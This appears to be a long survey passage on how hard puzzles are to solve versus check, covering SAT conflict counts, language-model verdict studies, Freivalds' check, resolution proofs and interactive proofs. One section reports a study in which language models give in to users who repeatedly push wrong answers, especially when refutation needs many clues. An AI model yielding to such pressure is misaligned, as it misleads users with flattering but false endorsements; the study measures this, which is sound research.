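The opposite experiment is to change how much work a program must do to solve a puzzle and see whether this affects language models. A common measure of this work is the conflict count, the number of dead ends a SAT solver reaches. At each dead end, a modern solver adds a clause that rules out the combination of choices that caused it, then backtracks. Unlike running time, the conflict count does not depend on the computer's speed.

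Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether conflict counts predict the errors of language models. The main test uses formulas built from graphs. Each line of the graph is a variable that equals 0 or 1, and each point requires the sum of its lines to be even or odd. For a point with three lines *x*, *y* and *z* and an odd requirement, four clauses rule out the four even combinations:

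- *x* or *y* or *z*
- *x* or not *y* or not *z*
- not *x* or *y* or not *z*
- not *x* or not *y* or *z*

The generator requires an odd sum at an odd number of points. This makes the formula UNSAT, because adding up the sums at all the points counts each line twice, once at each end, and so must give an even total.

Verma used two kinds of graph. A ladder has two rails joined by rungs, and cutting the two rails splits it in half. In an expander, every large group of points has many lines leading out, so no small cut exists. The size of the cut matters because SAT solvers use resolution, a rule that combines "*x* or *A*" with "not *x* or *B*" to give "*A* or *B*". A solver can work along a ladder from one end to the other, keeping track of whether the few lines at the current cut have an even or odd sum. On an expander it has to keep track of many lines at once, and it takes 512 clauses to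 state that just ten variables have an odd sum. Resolution proofs are exponentially long for expander formulas but polynomially long for ladder formulas.

The two kinds of formula have almost the same clause density, about 2.67, but on average the SAT solver Glucose had 3.3 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders at about 12 variables, and 51.4 times as many at about 60. At that largest size, the median counts were 5,550 and 117. The larger expanders were also harder for five other SAT solvers, with ratios between 32 and 227 at about 60 variables. Random UNSAT formulas of the same size with a density of 6 gave Glucose a median of only 43.5 conflicts, so density alone was a poor guide to how many conflicts it had.

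Verma then gave 243 instances to each of three language models and asked only for a verdict. The set included 60 instances from each of the four families in the table and three other instances. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, with unreadable answers counted as wrong.

| Family | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |
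| Expander, UNSAT | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder, UNSAT | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, UNSAT | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Ladder minus expander, in points | +20 | −32 | +17 |

If conflict counts predicted errors, all three models should have done better on ladders. Two did, but Llama 4 did much worse. The pooled gap was +1.7 points (p = 0.74), but it combines two sizeable differences in opposite directions, and at least Llama 4's is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Graph structure may well have affected the verdicts, but not in the same direction for every model. Across all the UNSAT instances, correct answers were slightly more common on formulas with more conflicts (correlation +0.15), the reverse of the prediction.

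A second test changed only the appearance of the formulas. A pigeonhole formula states that *n* + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only *n* holes. It is UNSAT, and it too has only exponentially long resolution proofs. Verma took the five standard formulas with three to seven holes and made 15 variants of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and their entries, which doesn't change the length of the shortest resolution proof. Llama 3.3 was right on all five standard forms but only 6.7% of the variants. Llama 4 was wrong on all five standard forms and right on 6.7% of the variants.

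Llama 3.3 may have recognised a textbook layout, but a follow-up test gave only modest support for this. On satisfiable formulas made to look like pigeonhole formulas, the model wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" 18.8% of the time, against 2.1% on random formulas of matching size and density. The relabelling test used only five base formulas, so it can't establish how common such effects are, but it is still a good reason to rename and shuffle every instance in a testbed, which takes almost no effort.

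Verma also looked at how much text models produced, since a model might work longer on harder puzzles even if it got them wrong. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra used a median of 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders. With larger puzzles and twice the limit, it used slightly more on expanders than on ladders, but the difference could easily be chance. The random UNSAT formulas, which were easiest for Glucose, were the ones on which Nemotron kept running out of tokens.

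These results are weaker evidence than a reader might expect from the ratio of 51, because the formulas in the verdict test were too small to reach it. They had 12 to 30 variables, since the models were wrong too often on larger formulas for a comparison. In the solver runs, the ratio of average conflicts was between 3.3 and 3.6 at sizes up to about 24 variables and reached 10 only at about 36. A larger ratio might have produced a consistent effect, but testing this would require models that can handle larger formulas.

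The study is also limited because it asked only for verdicts. Both headline families are entirely UNSAT, so accuracy on them only measures how often a model answers "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 called essentially every random formula satisfiable, including the 60 that were not, which suggests that its verdicts had little to do with search. Without a witness to check, a correct guess cannot be distinguished from a correct deduction. The three models also come from only two developers, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. A fourth, GPT-OSS-120B, gave no readable verdict on 189 of the 243 instances, and Verma left it out of the main analysis.

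### Difficulty depends on the method

The expander formulas are very hard for a solver that reasons only by resolution, but easy for one that recovers the linear equations encoded in the clauses. Each point of the graph stands for one equation modulo 2, which tracks only whether a sum is odd or even. A formula with 60 variables comes from a graph with 40 points, so its 160 clauses encode 40 equations. Each variable appears in two equations, so adding all 40 cancels every variable and leaves 0 = 1. Gaussian elimination finds contradictions like this in polynomial time.

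Large conflict counts can therefore reflect a weakness of one method. The same issue arises with integer programs, where the task is to choose the best quantities under linear constraints and some quantities must be whole numbers. Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, trained language models to write such problems and rewarded them when a solver had to search longer. The researchers note that a generator can increase the solver's effort by making problems larger, writing loose constraints or using badly scaled numbers, none of which makes the underlying problem harder.

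They guarded against this by rewarding problems close to a requested size and by measuring effort only after the program had simplified the problem. They also re-solved the finished problems with two programs not used in training. On warehouse location and graph-splitting, problems from their larger model took 1.7 to 5 times as much search after training as before. A puzzle testbed can use the same precautions. If several solvers with different methods all slow down while puzzle size stays constant, the difficulty is less likely to come from a weakness in one of them.

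### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, researchers often cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that large satisfiability puzzles were hard. The hypothesis, as Cook explains, was that solving satisfiability problems takes exponential time in the worst case. More exactly, the worst-case time for 3-SAT with *n* variables was supposed to be at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed *c* above zero. The best proven general method at the time took about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables that is roughly 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10<sup>30</sup> for exhaustive search. Under the hypothesis, better methods could lower the base of 1.307, but not arbitrarily close to 1.

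OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation showing that this was false. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The method uses no randomness and can count a formula's solutions. An internal Claude model discovered the result, which has a computer-checked proof in Lean.

It is therefore no longer correct to say that 3-SAT needs exponential time in this sense. Under the new bound, solving could still take vastly longer than checking. For example, a running time of 2<sup>*n*/log *n*</sup> would satisfy the bound, and with a million variables and base-2 logarithms that is about 2<sup>50,000</sup> steps. Only a polynomial-time method would close the gap in the sense of P versus NP.

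The new algorithms don't make puzzles easier to solve at the sizes that testbeds use. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every assignment unless a formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No formula that large fits in a computer's memory. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables. The largest formulas that Zhang and colleagues gave to a language model had 140 variables. Existing SAT solvers are much more likely than either algorithm to make a testbed's puzzles easy to solve.

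The refutation also doesn't affect the lower bounds for resolution, because they never depended on the hypothesis. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that pigeonhole formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs, and Alasdair Urquhart proved the same for expander formulas in 1987. These theorems apply only to resolution, whereas the hypothesis was a conjecture about every possible algorithm. An experimenter can still cite them as proof that a family of puzzles becomes exponentially hard for solvers that use only resolution. They don't establish how hard the puzzles are for a language model, which may use another method or guess.

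## Changing how hard an answer is to check

An experimenter can make an answer harder to check without changing the puzzle. They can give the checker time to read only some of the constraints, or use wrong answers that break only one constraint out of hundreds. They can also show the checker only part of a solution, or ask a question whose wrong answers don't contradict any single clue. This last method usually makes the question harder to solve as well, which limits how far the difficulty of checking can vary separately from the difficulty of solving.

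### Checking a sample of the clauses

Take a formula with 100 variables and 427 three-entry clauses, which puts it close to the threshold. A full check takes at most 1,281 look-ups, but a person might have time for only 50 clauses. Suppose the person draws 50 different clauses at random and accepts the assignment if all of them are true. If the formula has *m* clauses, of which the assignment violates *v*, and the checker reads *k*, then the chance of missing every violation is

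C(*m* − *v*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* clauses from *m*. The numerator counts the samples that contain no violated clause. When *v* is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − *k*/*m*, which here is 377/427, or about 88%.

| Violated clauses | Chance of a miss, reading 50 | Chance of a miss, reading 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 4.2% |
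| 20 | 7.8% | below 0.001% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a single violated clause, the checker has to read 406 of the 427 clauses, so sampling saves almost no work. If 20 clauses are violated, reading about 60 gives the same chance of catching at least one.

A spot check never rejects a correct assignment, so all its errors are false acceptances. How often it makes them depends on how many clauses the wrong answers violate. Setting the variables by coin toss violates about 53 clauses on average, and a sample of 50 clauses misses an answer that bad only about 0.1% of the time. A program like WalkSAT, stopped just short of a solution, may leave only one or two clauses violated, and the same spot check would usually accept its answer.

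An experimenter can produce wrong answers with a chosen number of violations by starting from a known solution, flipping some variables and counting the violated clauses with an exact checker. The count is necessary because flipping a variable breaks only the clauses that it alone satisfied. If there are none, the result is another solution.

A checker that reads every clause but sometimes misreads one has the opposite problem. If it mistakes a true clause for a false one 1% of the time, it will reject a correct assignment about 40% of the time with 50 clauses and almost 99% of the time with 427. Adding clauses can therefore raise the false rejection rate even though each clause is no harder to read.

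### Which errors the checker has to find

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, varied the number of errors in graph colourings, where an error is a line joining two points of the same colour. For each of 100 graphs, averaging 24 lines, they made a correct colouring, a copy with one point recoloured to match a neighbour, and a random colouring. The altered copies had 1.87 errors on average and the random colourings 7.36. When GPT-4 listed the errors, its reply contained no invented details for 24 of the altered copies and 66 of the random colourings.

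GPT-4 didn't necessarily check the random colourings more carefully. It also rejected 98 of the 100 correct colourings, and the researchers point out that a guessed error is more likely to be real when a colouring contains many errors. GPT-4 is now far behind current models, but a test full of badly wrong answers can still make a careless checker look competent.

How hard a wrong answer is to detect also depends on which model produced it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models as both solvers and checkers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. To compare solvers fairly, they measured false acceptances only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but 83% of those from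 Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The weaker solvers more often made easily visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

A better solver can therefore make checking harder even when the problems stay the same. With puzzles, an experimenter can reduce this effect by showing the checker only the assignment or the filled grid, without the solver's reasoning.

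Some constraints also take more work to check than others. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, planted errors in puzzles about planning delivery routes. The errors were in the puzzles rather than in proposed answers, but finding them takes similar work. A language model found 87% of the errors in puzzles with one type of constraint and 22% in puzzles with six.

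The share of errors the model found depended on the kind of constraint as well as the number of constraint types. Among puzzles with two types, the model found 94% of the errors when the second type was a choice of several depots, but only 60% when it was a limit on route length. In a breakdown by kind of error, it found more than 80% of vehicle capacity errors but no errors in distance limits or delivery times, which take calculation to detect. When the model wrote and ran code to do the calculations, it found at least 90% of the errors in each of the 48 puzzle variants.

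The model also found a smaller share of the errors when a puzzle contained more of them. This is compatible with the spot-check figures, because a checker can reject an answer after finding one error but has to find every error to repair it. Designers of a testbed have to specify whether the checker's task is to reject wrong answers or to repair them.

### Claims that take several clues to refute

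In the examples so far, a single violated clause is enough to reject an answer. In other puzzles a wrong answer may be consistent with every clue taken separately, so the checker has to combine clues to find the contradiction. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measure this difficulty by the smallest number of clues that together rule out a claim. If *C* is the set of clues and *a* is a false claim, then

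min<sub>k</sub>(*a*) = min { |*S*| : *S* ⊆ *C*, and *S* together with *a* has no solution }

where |*S*| is the number of clues in *S*. The basic rules of the puzzle always apply and don't count as clues.

For a small example, suppose a Dane, a Swede and a Pole live in houses numbered 1 to 3, one to a house. One of them owns a cat, one a dog and one a fish. There are three clues:

1. The Dane lives in house 1.
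2. The Swede owns the fish.
3. The dog lives in house 2.

The Swede can't live in house 1, where the Dane lives, or in house 2, where the dog lives, so the Swede lives in house 3. That means the Pole lives in house 2 and owns the dog, and the Dane owns the cat. We can now compare two wrong answers to the question "What does the Pole own?"

If someone answers "the fish", clue 2 alone refutes it. If someone answers "the cat", no single clue or pair of clues refutes it, but all three together do. The Swede has the fish, so the Dane must have the dog, but the Dane lives in house 1 and the dog lives in house 2. The puzzle and the question are the same in both cases, so the solver's task is the same and only the number of clues needed to refute the answer changes.

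The measure applies only to wrong answers. Confirming the correct answer, that the Pole owns the dog, means ruling out both the cat and the fish, which takes all three clues. The measure is also a minimum, so a reader who doesn't know which clues to combine may try many combinations before finding the contradiction.

### The yielding study

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied when language models give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. Their puzzle generator starts from a random solution and adds true clues until no other solution fits, then deletes clues until every remaining one is needed to keep the solution unique. It calculates the exact cost of each wrong answer to each eligible question, and two different solving programs had to agree on that cost.

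The researchers kept 12 puzzles and asked a shallow question and a deep question about each. For the shallow question, a single clue refutes any wrong answer. For the deep question, the chosen wrong answer takes exactly 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues to refute, with three puzzles at each level. The puzzles range from three houses with five or six clues to seven houses with 32 or 33 clues.

They also included 26 systems of linear equations with four, six or eight unknowns. Larger systems take more work to solve, but substituting a wrong answer into one equation will usually expose it. One system begins with 5*x* + *y* + 3*z* + 5*w* = −5, and the wrong answer is *x* = 2, *y* = −7, *z* = 4, *w* = −3. With those values the left side is 0 instead of −5. The same values satisfy the third of the four equations, so a checker who tried only that one would miss the error.

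Each conversation began with the question alone. A scripted user then pushed the wrong answer three times, in some versions with a false claim of expertise or an appeal to emotion. When a model's first reply did not give the wrong answer, the researchers recorded whether its last reply endorsed it. The table shows how often this happened, in percent, for eight models with their reasoning modes turned off.

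| Model | Shallow question | Deep question | Linear system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.0 | 57.8 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 55.3 | 15.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.7 | 35.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.3 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.1 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

All eight models gave in more often on deep questions than on shallow ones about the same puzzles. Overall, they gave in 6.4% of the time when the refutation took one clue and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16. The style of pressure hardly mattered across the study's full set of 200 questions, which also covered facts, opinions and personal choices. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than the fallacies or the emotional appeals did on average.

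However, the deep questions were also harder to solve. On deep questions that a model could usually answer correctly, it gave in 3.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% on those it usually could not. Models gave in about as often (38.6%) when they happened to begin with a correct answer to a question they usually got wrong. Shallow and deep questions therefore differ in how hard they are to solve as well as how hard they are to check. A further problem is that as the number of clues rises from 4 to 16, the puzzles also grow.

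The linear systems are better evidence that the difficulty of checking has an effect separate from the difficulty of solving. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of them, yet it endorsed the wrong answer in only 1.2% of its final replies. It endorsed the wrong answer at some point in 27.6% of these conversations but usually withdrew the endorsement later. Pooled over all eight models, the rate of wrong endorsements in final replies was about 6% for linear systems, the same as for shallow puzzles.

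A cleaner test would push different wrong answers to the same question, such as the fish and the cat in the example above. The generator already calculates how hard each wrong answer is to check, so this would take little extra work.

These rates are also not quite false acceptance rates. The user always pushed a wrong answer on the puzzles and equations, so a model that refused every suggestion would score perfectly. Measuring false rejections would also require conversations in which the model starts with a wrong answer and the user pushes the correct one.

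### Giving the checker more time

The researchers also gave two of the models more time to check answers by running them with reasoning at its maximum. Claude-Sonnet-5's solve rate on the deep puzzle questions rose from 69.9% to 100%, and GPT-5.6-Luna's rose from 24.4% to 98.1%. Neither model gave in on any puzzle or linear system in about 1,200 conversations. The comparison leaves out some of the hardest cases for Claude-Sonnet-5, because its replies on 14 items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems, exceeded the 64,000-token limit.

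More time may have helped the models check the user's claim, but it also let them solve the puzzle themselves. Once a model has the correct answer, it can reject any other without looking for a contradiction. To study checking alone, an experimenter would need a time limit long enough to refute the claim but too short to solve the puzzle. The linear systems allow such a limit, since substituting the claimed answer takes far less work than solving eight equations.

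### Hiding part of the solution

The deep questions are hard to check partly because the answer is a single word, so the checker has to reconstruct the rest of the grid. If the solver gave the whole grid, with every person, pet and job in place, the checker could use it as a witness and test the 32 or 33 clues one at a time.

An experimenter can use this to adjust the difficulty of checking in fairly small steps. Suppose the solver submits a full assignment to a formula with 100 variables, and the experimenter deletes 20 of the values before passing it on. The checker now has to decide whether some choice of those 20 values satisfies the formula, which could mean trying 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations. Each further deletion doubles that number, and deleting all 100 values leaves only the claim that the formula can be satisfied. The solver's task stays the same throughout.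 These counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, so the experimenter still has to measure it for the checker being used.

Deleting values can also change which answers are correct. If a wrong assignment has only one bad value and the experimenter deletes it, the checker can complete the rest into a solution. The experimenter therefore needs a solving program to relabel the shortened answers.

### When solving sets a limit on checking

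In principle, an experimenter could combine easy or hard solving with easy or hard checking. The table gives an example of each combination for a person working by hand.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to solve | A question that a single clue answers | "Write a long formula that has a solution", with no assignment attached |
| Hard to solve | Eight linear equations, answered with all eight values | A deep question about seven houses, answered in one word |

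A puzzle cannot be easy to solve but hard to check (the top-right combination) if it has only one correct answer and the checker can do whatever the solver did. The checker can solve the puzzle and compare the two answers, so checking takes at most as much work as solving plus the comparison. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. A method that always finds the unique answer can check a candidate answer in one run, whereas using a checker to find the answer may require trying exponentially many candidates. The argument fails if the checker lacks tools that the solver has, such as code execution.

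Language models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, even without being told to. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers rejected more correct answers as problems became harder. On hard problems, 39.1% of these false rejections included a mistake in the checker's own solution. False acceptances showed no consistent trend with problem difficulty. Checking this way can be about as hard as solving, even when an easier check exists.

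A task that is easy to solve but hard to check therefore needs many correct answers. One example is writing a satisfiable formula, which is easy at any size if the solver plants a solution by choosing an assignment first and then writing clauses it satisfies. A checker who receives only the formula has to decide whether any assignment satisfies it, which is the general satisfiability problem. Solving the task independently no longer helps the checker, because writing another satisfiable formula doesn't show whether this one is satisfiable.

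Having many correct answers isn't enough to make checking hard. *Answer Matching* gives the example of writing an odd number, which has infinitely many correct answers, yet anyone can check one by looking at its last digit. The planted formula must also be hard to judge, which naive planting doesn't guarantee.

This combination also depends on withholding the certificate. The solver knows the hidden assignment, and if it attached that assignment, the checker would need only one pass through the clauses. A supervisor could therefore reject any formula submitted without a certificate. This rule is reasonable when an honest solver can supply a certificate with little effort, but it can't help where no short certificate exists.

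### Freivalds' check for matrix products

Matrix multiplication is a useful test of this limit because the answer is unique. A matrix here is a square grid of numbers, and each entry of a product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for checking a product, although Lu and colleagues, who included matrix multiplication among their nine tasks, wrote that checking one "offers no such shortcut" as Sudoku and satisfiability have. Even with Freivalds's shortcut, the gap between solving and checking isn't exponential.

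Suppose a solver claims that *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. The obvious check is to multiply *A* and *B* again, which takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications by the school method. In Freivalds' check, the checker picks a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. Each of these three products takes at most *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, so the whole check takes at most 3*n*<sup>2</sup>.

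Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the solver claims (4, 6) and (10, 13). There are four possible random lists:

| *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | Claimed *C* times *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accepts |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | accepts |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | rejects |
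| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | rejects |

A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes at most half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Suppose a wrong entry is in column *j*. Once the checker has drawn all the other numbers in *r*, the two sides can agree in that entry's row for at most one value of the *j*th number. That number is equally likely to be zero or one, so the two sides differ at least half the time.

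Each repeat of the check with a new random list halves the bound on the chance of accepting a wrong product, so after 20 rounds that chance is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, those rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product.

Sampling entries would be much less effective. If one of the million entries is wrong, a checker that recomputes 50 of them at random will miss it 99.995% of the time. Freivalds' check adds together many randomly chosen entries, so a single wrong entry affects about half of the possible tests. Some encodings of logical proofs also spread an error across many possible tests.

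The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For 4×4 matrices, recomputing the product takes 64 multiplications and one round of the check takes up to 48, so a language model working by hand gains little. A checking shortcut can therefore make little difference at the sizes used in a particular test.

### Crossing the two settings

No published study appears to have combined every level of solving difficulty with every level of checking difficulty. Among puzzle studies, the yielding study comes closest. Its linear systems become harder to solve while refuting a wrong answer still takes about one substitution, but the study has no matching set in which only checking becomes harder.

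Zhou and colleagues tested combinations of problem difficulty, solver strength and checker strength. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often models solved it, but did not control how hard an answer was to check. When a checker failed more often on hard problems, one likely reason was that it could not solve them itself.

An experimenter could fill such a grid by planting solutions in formulas of several sizes, then deleting different shares of the values in each submitted assignment before the checker receives it. The experimenter would test each size with every share of deletions, using both answers that the checker could complete and answers that it could not. For a checker with the solver's tools, even the hardest checks at each size would take no more work than solving the formula from scratch.

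## Claims that no short answer can prove

A single puzzle can produce one claim that is trivial to check and another that takes years of computer time. *Schur Number Five* (2017) proved that 160 is the largest *n* for which the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured with five colours so that no equation *a* + *b* = *c* has all its numbers in one colour. A list of 160 colours proves that 160 is possible, and a program can test the list against all 6,400 equations almost instantly. The proof that 161 is impossible takes up more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes.

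The table compares some common claims about puzzles. "None known" means nobody has found a kind of certificate that is short for every instance.

| Claim | Short certificate if it is true | Short refutation if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a three-colouring of the graph" | The colouring itself | One line whose ends share a colour |
| "The graph has no three-colouring" | None known | A three-colouring |
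| "This Sudoku has only one solution" | None known | A second solution |
| "This tour is the shortest" | None known | A shorter tour |
| "This formula has exactly *N* solutions" | None known | *N* + 1 solutions, if *N* is small and the true count is higher |

The Sudoku entry applies to increasingly large grids, because a solving program can usually rule out a second solution very quickly on a standard grid.

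Claims about uniqueness, shortest tours and counts can all be restated as claims that some formula is UNSAT. To show that a Sudoku solution is unique, the solver adds a clause requiring at least one cell to differ from it, then shows that the enlarged puzzle has no solution. The six-clause formula in the first section has exactly four solutions. Listing them proves that there are at least four. To prove that there is no fifth, the solver can add four clauses, each excluding one of the listed solutions, and show that the ten-clause formula is UNSAT. A formula with a million solutions would need a million extra clauses.

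Some restricted puzzles do have short certificates for such claims. A graph needs more than two colours exactly when it contains a loop with an odd number of points, such as a triangle, so showing one of these loops proves that two colours are not enough. Four points that are all joined to one another prove that three colours are not enough, but some graphs need a fourth colour without containing such a group. One example is a ring of five points, all joined to a sixth point in the middle.

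A claim that a solution is optimal can also have a short certificate. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks about the largest flow through a network. Suppose water can take two routes from a source to a drain. The first has a pipe of capacity 3 followed by one of capacity 5, and the second has a pipe of capacity 4 followed by one of capacity 2. Sending 3 units along the first route and 2 along the second gives a flow of 5. The pipes of capacity 3 and 2 form a cut, meaning that removing them separates the source from the drain, so no flow can exceed their total capacity of 5. The flow and the cut together prove that 5 is the maximum. Nobody knows a comparable certificate that works for every shortest-tour problem.

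### Resolution proofs

MathConstraint accepts a correct answer of "no solution" without evidence, but a testbed can ask for a proof. Take these four clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

Each resolution step combines two clauses by removing a variable that one contains and the other negates. Any assignment that satisfies both old clauses must satisfy the new one. Three steps are enough here:

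| New clause | Made from | Variable removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5. *x* | 1 and 2 | *y* |
| 6. not *x* | 3 and 4 | *y* |
| 7. (empty) | 5 and 6 | *x* |

The empty clause has no entry that could be true, so no assignment satisfies it. Since it follows from the original four clauses, no assignment satisfies all of them either. A checker only needs to confirm that each step applies the rule correctly and that the last clause is empty.

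SAT solvers usually write their proofs in a more compact format called DRAT. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a DRAT certificate as a list of the clauses that the solver deduced, in order, ending with the empty clause. The list doesn't record which earlier clauses each one came from, so the checker has to work this out, usually by assuming that the new clause is false and following the forced choices until it reaches a contradiction.

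For the four clauses above, a DRAT proof can consist of just "*x*" and the empty clause. To test "*x*", the checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true and clause 2 fails, so the checker can now use "*x*" as a fact. Clause 3 then forces *y* to be true and clause 4 fails, which confirms the empty clause. DRAT also allows some steps that don't follow logically but can never turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one.

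A newer format, LRAT, adds hints about which earlier clauses to use. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), these hints made formally verified checking more efficient, where the checker's own correctness has a computer-checked proof. Such proofs are feasible because checkers are much smaller and simpler than solvers, as *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) explains. With a verified checker, a bug in the solver matters much less, because a faulty deduction fails the check.

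A proof checker confirms only that the formula is unsatisfiable. If a programmer mistranslated the puzzle into clauses, the proof is valid for the formula but doesn't show that the original puzzle has no solution.

### How much work a long proof takes to check

In *Schur Number Five*, solving the problem took over 14 years of processor time, spread across many processors, and checking the proof took just over 36 years. Checking was therefore harder than solving, but a formally verified program did it, so no human had to follow the argument.

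Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) gave another large proof in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. It shows that the whole numbers cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. This saves storage, but the person checking has to redo much of the work.

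*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a reconstruction of this proof. Solving took 508 processor-days, converting the proof into a more detailed format took 871, and checking it with a formally verified program took 2,608. The conversion increased the proof's size from 175 to 389 terabytes, but the checker used at most 67 megabytes of memory.

Many steps in such proofs are unnecessary. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019) describes 224 gigabytes of proofs about a geometric problem, of which the checker used only about a tenth of the steps. In *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026), a formally verified checker needed less time and memory than the solver that produced the proofs. But these checks all take far more work than the 1,200 look-ups that confirm a solution to a 400-clause formula. For some families, such as the expander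 formulas, every resolution proof is exponentially long.

### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

A checker can sometimes avoid a long proof by asking the solver unpredictable questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, and they call the solver the prover and the checker the verifier. The protocol must have a proven upper limit on the chance that the checker rejects a true claim from an honest solver. It must also have a proven, very small limit on the chance that the checker accepts a false claim, whatever the solver does.

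Suppose the solver claims that two graphs have different structures, so that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair, but the checker can still test the claim. It secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the names of its points and asks the solver which graph it picked. If the graphs really differ, a solver with enough computing power can always tell. If they have the same structure, the solver can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. When the checker repeats the test with a new random choice and shuffle each time, the chance of guessing correctly 24 times in a row is about one in 17 million.

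### The sum-check protocol

Interactive proofs can also check a count of solutions. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the method, called the sum-check protocol, in the early 1990s.

Take the formula "*x*<sub>1</sub> or *x*<sub>2</sub>", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

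equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when both variables are false. Adding up its values over all four assignments gives the number of solutions, which is 3. The checker wants to confirm this total without doing the addition. The trick is that *f* also has a value when the variables are numbers other than 0 and 1.

1. The solver claims that the count is 3. It leaves *x*<sub>1</sub> open as *x*, adds up *f* over both values of *x*<sub>2</sub>, and sends the result. For *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 the expression is *x*, and for *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 it is *x* + 1 − *x* = 1, so the message is *x* + 1.
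2. The checker evaluates the message at 0 and at 1, which gives 1 and 2. They add up to 3, as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random value for *x*<sub>1</sub>, say 5. The message equals 6 there, so the solver must now show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 6.
4. The solver sends *f*(5, *x*), which is 5 + *x* − 5*x* = 5 − 4*x*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
5. The checker picks a random value for *x*<sub>2</sub>, say 3. The second message gives 5 − 12 = −7. The checker evaluates the original expression itself and gets 5 + 3 − 15 = −7. The two agree, so it accepts.

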